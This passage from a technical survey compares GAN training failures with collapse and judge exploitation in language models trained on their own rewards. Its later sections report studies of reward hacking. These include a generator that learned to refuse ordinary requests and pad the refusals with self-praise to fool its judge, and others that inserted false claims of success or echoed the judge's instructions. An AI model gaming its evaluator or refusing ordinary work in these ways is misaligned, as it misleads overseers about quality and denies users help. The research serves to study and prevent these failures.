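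Lag of this kind can cause overshooting, but the proof covers only a single update, so it does not show that the system cycles. The experiment has two changes of direction in five rounds, which noise could also produce. The accuracies also measure only difficulty, so we can't tell from them whether the fifth questioner returned to the third one's type of question or found a new type that was equally hard.

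Two newer designs are worth watching for real cycles. URPO, described in the previous section, keeps training its judge, but on answers whose correct ranking is known, which should keep the judge stable. The judge in *J-Zero* (2026) has less to keep it stable. A proposer learns to write tasks on which the judge will give the solver low scores, the solver learns to get high scores, and the judge then trains on preference pairs from the same loop. The judge does not directly oppose the solver, but it changes with the data the other two produce, so it could in principle forget what it learned earlier.

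Most of the failures that researchers have documented in these loops are one-way declines rather than oscillations. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) summarises the record of proposer–solver methods as rapid early gains, then instability and collapse within a few rounds as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* likewise found that the variety of the proposer's questions stagnates early in training.

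*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure, in which a single model wrote short programs and predicted their output. The reward for each prediction was the share of the model's 16 predictions that agreed with it. When Pu and colleagues trained on programs without first checking that they ran and gave a consistent output, the reward rose to its maximum within about 200 steps while accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. The model did not recover, because once all 16 predictions agree, they all get the same reward and GRPO stops changing the model. A GAN's judge would by then have learned to reject the repeated answer and pushed the generator to produce something else.

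## Collapse onto a few outputs

Mode collapse is the best-known failure of GANs. The outputs of language models that judge themselves also become less varied, and researchers often call this mode collapse too, but the cause is different. A GAN's judge learns to give lower scores to whatever the generator overproduces, whereas a majority vote among a language model's own answers rewards an answer for being common.

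### The ring of eight clusters

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed the GAN version on the ring of eight clusters from the previous section, each a Gaussian distribution. Their generator also moved from cluster to cluster without settling, instead of putting an eighth of its points in each.

Each generator update treats the judge as fixed, and against a fixed judge the best strategy is to produce only the point with the highest score. Suppose the generator overproduces cluster 1 and neglects cluster 2. The formula for the optimal judge D* then gives these scores:

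| Cluster | Generator's share | Judge's score | Share after the generator's best response | Score after the judge retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.29 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.76 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 3 to 8, each | 11% | 0.53 | 0% | 1 |

The generator scores 0.76 by moving all its outputs to cluster 2, while a perfect generator would average only 0.53 against the same judge. Once the judge retrains, cluster 2 has the lowest score, so the generator moves its outputs again. Real updates are too small to make the whole move at once, and Metz and colleagues describe each update as a partial collapse towards a single point.

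The GAN objective requires the generator to choose the outputs that do best after the judge has responded to them, so it does not favour collapse onto a few outputs. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that alternating gradient updates ignore this response when they compute the generator's step.

Metz and colleagues tested this explanation with a technique called unrolling, which includes the judge's next few updates in the calculation of the generator's gradient. With ten such updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there. Training the judge for ten steps between generator updates is not equivalent, because the generator's gradient would still be calculated as if the resulting judge were fixed.

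Collapse also varies in degree. In a larger test, each image combined three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With a judge a quarter of the generator's size, the ordinary GAN produced about 31 combinations, and ten-step unrolling produced 327. With a judge half the generator's size, the ordinary GAN produced 628 and the unrolled one 817. People who look at a few images may not notice that some combinations are missing. Metz and colleagues point out that dropping rare kinds of image tends to make the samples look better, because the generator can concentrate on the most typical ones.

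### How a majority vote sharpens a model

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "sharpening" for any process that tilts a model towards responses it gives a higher self-reward. Searching for those responses can take a lot of computation, and training can do that work in advance.

For a majority vote, the effect follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other. If p is the majority answer's probability, one full update changes it to

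$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose β is 1, the most likely answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, and the right answer has probability 0.35. The remaining 0.25 is spread thinly over many other answers.

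| Full updates | Wrong majority | Right answer | All others | Chance of a right answer among 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 73% |

After six updates, the chance in the last column has fallen to 7%. The right answer started only five percentage points behind the leading answer, but its probability shrinks at the same rate as that of the rarest mistake because the vote rewards only the leading answer.

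If the two answers swap places, the same arithmetic raises accuracy from 40% to 93%, which is why developers use the method at all.

He and colleagues prove that repeated voting of this kind ends with all the probability on the answer that won the first vote. Different texts that lead to that answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another, so in theory the model settles on one answer but can still reach it in many ways.

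### What the proof assumes

In the proof, He and colleagues replace the KL penalty's reference with the current model at every update, which lets the updates accumulate. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that if the reference stays at the starting model, exact optimisation reaches its solution in the first update and returns the same distribution every time after that. In the example, the wrong answer would then stop at 0.64 and the right one at 0.21. The right answer still becomes less likely in the first update, but later updates do not lower its probability further.

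A fixed reference offers little protection with the penalties used in practice, though. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.001 in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At that value, solving the objective exactly even once would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$, which is total collapse. Hwang and Hwang (2026) point out in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that GRPO weakens the penalty further. It divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the rewards' standard deviation, which shrinks as the answers converge.

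According to the theorem, each update should also multiply the combined share of all the other answers by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when β is 1. This rate holds only near the end, and only if every update goes all the way to the optimum. In the example, the factors are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. Actual training takes one gradient step after each vote, and if that step covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor approaches 0.94. One inequality in the proof is reversed, because it treats the final rate as a minimum for every step when the earlier steps are slower. The conclusion still holds, because the other answers lose probability at each step and their share cannot level off above zero.

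The proof also assumes that the same answer wins every vote. He et al. tested this assumption on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answer never changed, and its share grew from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. But ordinary training uses far fewer samples. With eight, the right answer in the example gets more votes than the wrong one 36% of the time, and a full update would then raise its share to 0.59, making it the leading answer.

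*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds for such near ties. In one simulated question, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the runs. Shared parameters can also shift the odds, since an update that makes a trailing answer less likely may do the same to one of the two leaders. The starting majority therefore predicts the outcome reliably only when its lead is clear.

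### Rise and fall in training

He and colleagues also ran the training, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with about 17,000 math problems from the DAPO collection. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

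The five rewards failed in three ways:

| Intrinsic reward | What raises it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement between final answers | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
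| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The product of token probabilities favours short answers because every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.003%. Averaging over the tokens removes that bias but favours answers padded with repeated phrases, which are easy to predict and so raise the average. Neither failure follows from the theorem about final answers.

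He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward, and checked whether its most likely answer was correct before and after training. On 22 problems, correctness did not change, and training only made the model more confident. On two problems the answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward had usually been correct already.

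Training on one problem can still help on another. In a further experiment, the model trained on problems where its most confident sample was mostly wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved in the first experiment, so the result shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but not how often this helps.

He et al. conclude that the decline is a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards rather than an engineering problem. Their tuning supports this for one small model on one dataset. Among the other models, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs did not collapse during the run. They base a diagnostic called the Model Collapse Step on this difference.

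### From one problem to all of them

The size of the training set matters even more. He et al. trained a model on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. The results for the three smallest sizes held in all three repetitions.

Training on the small sets did not keep the model's answers varied. With 32 problems, the vote reward soon approached 1, which means that nearly all the samples for each problem agreed. Sharpening was complete on those problems, but it had not damaged the model's performance on others. Even when He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, accuracy on two outside competition sets rose. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single competition, it likewise gave the same answer each time to nearly every problem, and its accuracy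 stayed high.

A model can collapse in two ways. It can give the same answer every time it is given a particular problem, or it can give the same answer to different problems, which does far more harm.

Shafayat and colleagues recorded the second kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, which they trained on DAPO with 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. Accuracy on other competitions peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. Just as accuracy began to fall, the vote reward and the distance from the base model both jumped. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with "1", preceded by incoherent text that was close to random. Only the final answer, which earned the reward, had become uniform.

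Sharpening the answers to each problem separately can't explain this, so training on some problems must have changed the model's answers to others. "1" was not the most common answer to every problem at the start. Also, at 16 problems per step, the model had worked through fewer than 10,000 of the 17,398 problems when accuracy peaked, so it had seen few of them more than once.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes it to the parameters that the problems share. The simplest version of the model has N problems with two possible answers each. The log-odds $z_i$ between the two answers to problem i change at the rate

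$$\dot z_i = \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)}_{\text{the problem's own votes}} + \underbrace{\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle}_{\text{shared push}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, F is a vote's average push towards the leading answer, ⟨F⟩ is the mean of F over all problems, and λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem. The first term shrinks as N grows because each problem receives a smaller share of the training, but the second does not, because the shared parameters accumulate the push from every problem.

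If the model initially favors one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, the shared updates cancel out at first. Sampling noise then creates a small bias towards one answer. With three samples per vote, problems whose leading answer has a probability below 79% amplify that bias, and those above 79% dampen it. With a larger training set, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem, so the bias has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the bias outweighs the model's initial preferences on individual problems, and the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them.

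That critical number depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. By Ding's formula, raising the leading answer's probability from 62% to 73% on every problem increases the critical number about ninefold. This agrees with another result from Shafayat and colleagues, who saw no collapse when they trained for three passes on only the easiest third of DAPO.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But forecasts for individual runs, calculated from the network's state before training, were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse. The explanation is plausible for large models, but nobody can yet use it to calculate a safe number of problems for such a model.

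Fixing the labels is a simpler protection. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes once, from the base model, and used them as labels throughout training. Training became stable and reached an accuracy comparable to that of updating the votes as the model trained. The model can no longer earn a high reward by answering "1" to everything, because the labels don't change to match its answers, but labels that were wrong at the start also stay wrong.

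### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers can also add exploration, meaning any term in the reward or the loss that keeps the model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang worked out how strong such a term must be for a single problem with n possible answers. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

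$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

Take ten answers and a c of 0.2. The forces then balance at two values of M, 0.24 and 0.76. A leading answer that starts below 24% falls back until all ten are equally likely, while one that starts above 24% moves towards 76%. In general there are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, which is 0.10 for ten answers, one answer ends up in the lead from almost any start.
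- If c is between 1/n and n/(4(n−1)), or between 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the starting probabilities decide whether one answer takes over.
- If c is above n/(4(n−1)), the answers always return to equal probability. M(1−M) is never more than 1/4, so no leading answer can hold its position.

These boundaries apply to the agreement reward. For a majority vote with 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang obtained boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works for one reward may be much too weak for another.

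Their analysis also shows that if exploration treats all answers alike, it does not change how they rank. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but no setting lets it move that answer ahead of a wrong majority.

A different form of exploration pays a bonus for rare answers. Suppose each of G samples gets an extra reward of c times −log(s), where s is the share of the samples that gave the same answer. Near collapse, G−1 samples agree and one differs. Each sample in the majority gets 1 from the vote plus a small bonus, c log(G/(G−1)), while the lone sample gets only its bonus, c log G. The lone sample therefore earns more if

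$$c\log(G-1) > 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

The threshold is 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64 if training adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added after the division must be roughly two to three times as large to keep a model with varied answers from collapsing.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on 128 problems from the MATH-500 math benchmark, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and groups of 8. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of its samples, and excluded problems that were nearly unanimous from the start. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed by step 200. A bonus of 0.6, just above the threshold, cut this to 2% or less. The same bonus added after the division had no visible effect.

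With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But pass@1, the accuracy of a single sample, was 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Pass@1 was 35.4% before training, so the bonus preserved variety but eliminated almost the entire gain from training.

A good selector could in principle use the extra variety. When Hwang and Hwang had a separate reward model pick the best of 32 samples, its choice was correct on 56.9% of the problems for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the model trained without it. The untrained model reached 60.3% in the same test, so on these problems neither form of training improved on selecting from the untrained model's samples.

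### Two other meanings of collapse

"Model collapse" often refers to a process that involves no judge, in which each model trains on text that earlier models wrote. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) summarise the evidence that rare kinds of output disappear in this process and that quality gradually declines without enough good data from elsewhere. Researchers still disagree about how serious and how avoidable this is.

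The basic cause is sampling. A sentence type that makes up 1% of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a successor that learns only from that sample may never produce it. The loss is partly luck, and a common output is as likely to become slightly rarer as slightly more common. A majority vote, in contrast, makes the leading answer more common on average at every step, even with unlimited samples. Larger samples therefore help preserve rare outputs, but they don't stop a majority vote from favoring the leading answer. They can even make that effect more certain, because they reduce the noise that sometimes lets a runner-up win.

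The other meaning concerns ordinary chatbots, whose writing tends to sound alike. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of the content words in each model's poems, compared with 25% in a much smaller collection of published poems.

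Each of these models still rhymed thousands of different words, most of them rarely. Matthews and Hamilton therefore describe them as lazy rather than incapable. Someone who wants variety from such a model can ask for many poems and keep the unusual ones. This stops working after a long run of majority voting, because the alternatives have become too rare to turn up.

### Why a self-judging model stays collapsed

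A collapsed GAN often shifts to different outputs, but a collapsed self-judging model tends to keep producing the same ones. Once all the samples agree, GRPO has no difference between them left to reinforce, as in the experiment by Pu and colleagues.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether this lasts. They trained language models on multiple-choice questions with majority voting and considered a question decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

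Exploration can undo a collapse, but this takes a larger exploration term than preventing one. In the ten-answer case above, a term of 0.10 is enough to keep nearly equal answers from collapsing, but undoing a collapse takes 0.28. Hwang and Hwang tested the threshold for undoing a collapse with a language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. The predicted threshold for their groups of 16 samples was 0.24. When they slowly raised the exploration term, the collapsed model spread its answers again at or very close to that value in all four repetitions.

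The contrast with GANs has exceptions. Metz and colleagues note that GANs that settle usually still miss part of the data, so a GAN's collapse can be permanent too. In the single-letter experiment, the model's answers to some of the collapsed questions switched to a different letter during training, which Hwang and Hwang attribute to the parameters that the questions share. No judge had rejected the old letter, and the reward did not make the new one more likely to be correct.

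## Outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses

Training makes an output more likely when the judge scores it highly, even if the score is wrong. Judge exploitation, in which the judge's score rises but true quality does not, can therefore happen without intent.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify exploits by target. The simplest exploits exaggerate surface features that often accompany good answers, such as length, neat formatting or agreement with the user. Others present faulty reasoning that looks sound, influence the judge itself, or tamper with the tests and tools that produce the reward.

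GANs can fail in a similar way, because the generator has no reason to correct a flaw that the discriminator misses or barely penalises.

### The droplets in StyleGAN's images

StyleGAN, a GAN from Nvidia, produced some of the most realistic artificial faces of its time, but most of its images contained a blob that looked like a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blob through the generator's layers. It first appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 pixels and grew stronger at higher resolutions, even in images where a viewer might not notice it. They called the blob puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect it.

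The cause was a normalisation step in the generator, which builds an image from many feature maps (grids of numbers that each represent a visual pattern). The step rescaled each map separately to a standard average and spread, which erased any information about how strong the maps were relative to one another.

A large spike in one place gets around this. Suppose a map has 4,096 values with a standard deviation of 1. Changing one value to 640 raises the standard deviation to about 10, so the normalisation shrinks every other value tenfold. The size of the spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, but the spike also leaves a blob in the picture.

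Karras and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis, but two observations support it. Removing the normalisation eliminated the droplets, and the rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the droplets to the generator's architecture, which encourages some of its internal values to escalate.

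The droplets began as a way around a defect in the generator, and they persisted because the discriminator did not penalise them enough to outweigh their benefit. Karras and colleagues removed them by redesigning the normalisation, without training the discriminator specifically on droplets. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones, only moved from 4.40 to 4.39 after the redesign, so it too had largely failed to reflect the flaw.

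Other blind spots come from the discriminator's design, so they can persist even when it trains on the generator's outputs throughout. *SSD-GAN* (2020) argues that discriminators lose fine detail, or high frequencies, when they shrink an image from layer to layer, so the generator gets no training signal to get that detail right. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that discriminators can generally detect high frequencies but have trouble when they are faint, as they are in natural images. Adding a discriminator that works on the frequencies directly helped, but generated images remained easy to identify from their frequencies alone.

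### A higher pass rate with the same accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured exploitation in a self-judging loop, mainly using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored each answer for correctness without seeing the right one. Each DPO pair consisted of an answer the model accepted and one it rejected for the same question.

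After two rounds, a program checked the model's final answers on new questions against the correct answers. The judge had no access to this check and training did not use it, so the model could not learn to satisfy it.

Zhou also turned off the model's reasoning and had it answer in a fixed format. This kept accuracy near 20% on problems the model mostly solves when it reasons, so there were many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

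On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge passed 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% after it. Accuracy was 20.9% before and 20.2% after. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on three quantities:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

Here a is accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and t is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Before training, f was 0.65 and t was 0.96, which gives a gap of 0.51. After training, the gap was 0.735, so about two thirds of it was already there before training because the judge was lenient. Training added the rest by raising f to about 0.9.

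Because one model played both roles, the answers could have become more convincing or the judge could have become more lenient. Zhou separated the two possibilities by having a frozen copy of the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 questions. The frozen judge's acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so changes in the answers are enough to explain the rise. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, which differs from the familiar bias towards long answers. These shorter answers were cleanly structured but contained faulty arithmetic.

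In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted and kept everything else the same. The gap then changed by less than 0.01, so the judge's reward, not DPO, caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only three points in this control, so the training was too short or too weak to teach the model much even with perfect rewards. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward therefore doesn't show that a self-judge can never help.

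Exploitation also didn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### What the bound on the gap means

The gap is the pass rate minus accuracy, and no pass rate is higher than 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 minus accuracy, whatever the judge or training method. Zhou presents this limit as "falsifiable", but it is true by arithmetic. An experiment could violate the version in the table below, which uses accuracy before training, but only if training made the model less accurate.

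| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion, GSM8K without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4 billion, grade-school mathematics with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound limits how much exploitation is possible, but doesn't measure how likely it is. A model that is right 20% of the time could have a gap of up to 0.8, but with a strict judge the gap could also be close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training on its own verdicts had a weaker effect. The bound is still a reason to worry most about hard tasks, where models make many errors and developers most want a substitute for human judgement.

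### Other judges accept many of the same errors

If the model had only learned to exploit quirks of its own judge, a different judge should catch the errors. Zhou had several other models score the answers of the 4-billion-parameter model from before and after training. This table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
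|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, which must all agree | 44% | 55% |

The strict panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and its average over three training runs was 65%. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57, or 48%. The judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so adding more judges helps less than one might expect.

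The columns before training show that the panel was already poor at rejecting wrong answers. In this run, training raised its acceptance of them by only 11 points. Much of the 55% therefore reflects how readily these judges accept a plausible wrong answer from any source, but acceptance rose for every judge, so training did make the problem worse.

Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%. A generator trained to satisfy several judges at once seems to find errors that other judges also accept.

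### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks instead of working out whether it is correct. Asking the judge to be more careful helped little. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question test.

The remedy was to require the judge to write its own answer first and accept the answer under review only if the two matched. The judge could see the answer under review throughout. With this change, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answers were correct 97% of the time. Results on the full test set were about the same when the judge solved the problems without seeing the answer under review.

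A second bound explains why this works, and it is more informative than the first. If the judge really does solve the problem independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, therefore cannot exceed its own error rate:

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where s is the judge's own accuracy on these problems. With s at 0.93, f can be at most 0.07. The careful judge's rate of 0.719 was ten times that, so it cannot have been comparing the answer with an independent solution, whatever its instructions said.

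Zhou attributes the whole improvement to committing to an answer first, but other things changed too. A fixed matching rule replaced the judge's free choice of score, and the answer-first judge may have had more room to reason. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, whereas the answer-first judge in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. It is unclear how much of the improvement each change explains.

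The experiment was also unusually favourable to the remedy. The generator answered without reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, while the judge could reason and was right more than 90% of the time. In ordinary training a model usually reasons in both roles, so its advantage as a judge would be smaller.

Choosing among outputs can be enough to exploit a less capable judge, even without training. In a test on programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. When the same small model was the judge, the rate at which it passed the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program to choose from and by 59 points with 16. The true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

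When this small judge had to write its own solution before judging, the gap increased to 0.64. The same change reduced the gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. Answering first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. The matching rule also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which essays and advice don't have.

When the judge that solved problems without seeing the generator's answer provided the reward in the GSM8K loop, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This remedy kept the reward from becoming inflated, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

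### Generators exploit separate judges too

A generator can exploit a judge even when the two don't share weights. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained generators on rewards from separate judges. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its scores, and it later evaluated the generators.

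Judges that didn't reason before giving a score failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most generators eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold standard rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring, learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround its refusals with text that misled the judge, including praise of its own response. Liu and colleagues found this in all 100 examples they inspected. The gold standard's scores had risen along with the judge's, so reasoning before scoring had appeared to solve the problem. The gold standard still rewarded the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it.

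The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's outputs to the baseline's in about 90% of comparisons, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5.

A likely explanation is that the judge picked up some of the gold standard's weaknesses by learning from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those written examples, the generators exploited the new judges but no longer earned high scores from the gold standard. Shared weights cannot explain the earlier high scores, because the generator was a Llama model and the judge a Qwen model.

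A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will withstand training. The 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also concludes that the most accurate judge on static tests does not necessarily provide the best reward. In one of its runs, the generator's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, peaked at 803 and later fell to 501, below the 542 of a generator whose judge had received no special training.

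Written criteria don't remove the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of specific requirements. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of requirements newly marked as met by the judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

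The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited an answer that met only part of a requirement, inferred something the answer did not state, or accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. Even when training used the stronger judge, models that evaluated the answers without a list preferred the ones written before training. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise, and the lists did not penalise this enough.

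*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) documents self-praise in a different task. The generator predicts what a computer system, such as a terminal or a website, will return after an action, and a language model scores the prediction. The generator learned to insert statements that the operation had succeeded and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The developers' fixes included hiding the generator's reasoning from the judge, having the judge grade predictable content by exact match, and basing a tenth of the reward on checks run by a program.

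### What shared weights add

In Zhou's experiments, the gap between pass rate and accuracy reached 0.40 when a Qwen model trained against a Llama judge, compared with 0.61 when the model judged itself on the same 128 questions. Shared weights may not account for all of this difference of about 0.2.

However, the Llama judge was stricter even before training. Its acceptance rates on the full test set imply an initial gap of about 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the Qwen self-judge. Most of the difference was therefore probably there from the start. A fairer test would compare two equally strict judges, only one of which shared the generator's weights.

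Shared weights could still make this worse, because updates to the generator might also make the judge more lenient, although the frozen copy in Zhou's experiment suggests that this was not the main cause there. The judge might also share the generator's misconceptions, or favour text that resembles its own.

A separate judge can also resist exploitation, at least for a while. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a frozen judge of about 26 billion parameters. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers, so that about 80% of the answers it gave a 0.8 probability of being correct should be correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly what it reached when the reward was based on the correct answers. They saw no sign of exploitation over 100 steps.

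That run was short, given that the most effective exploits in Liu and colleagues' experiments emerged only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The judge in that run was also much larger than the generator and had help from labels, and a plain self-judging loop has neither advantage. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average probability of 0.28, although just 17% were correct. Zhou also found the largest gaps when accuracy was low.

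### Why a self-judge keeps rewarding the same exploit

Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of a language model's outputs and raises the judge's score by 0.5. If β is 0.1 in the KL-penalised objective, one full update multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and its share rises from 1% to 60%. If the updated model becomes the new reference and the judge still gives the same bonus, the next update raises the share above 99%.

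An ideal GAN discriminator would change its scores between those two updates. If a feature appears in 60% of the generated outputs and 1% of the real data, the formula for D* gives outputs with that feature a score of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.60), or 0.016. The feature would then lower an output's score, so the next update would make the feature rarer.

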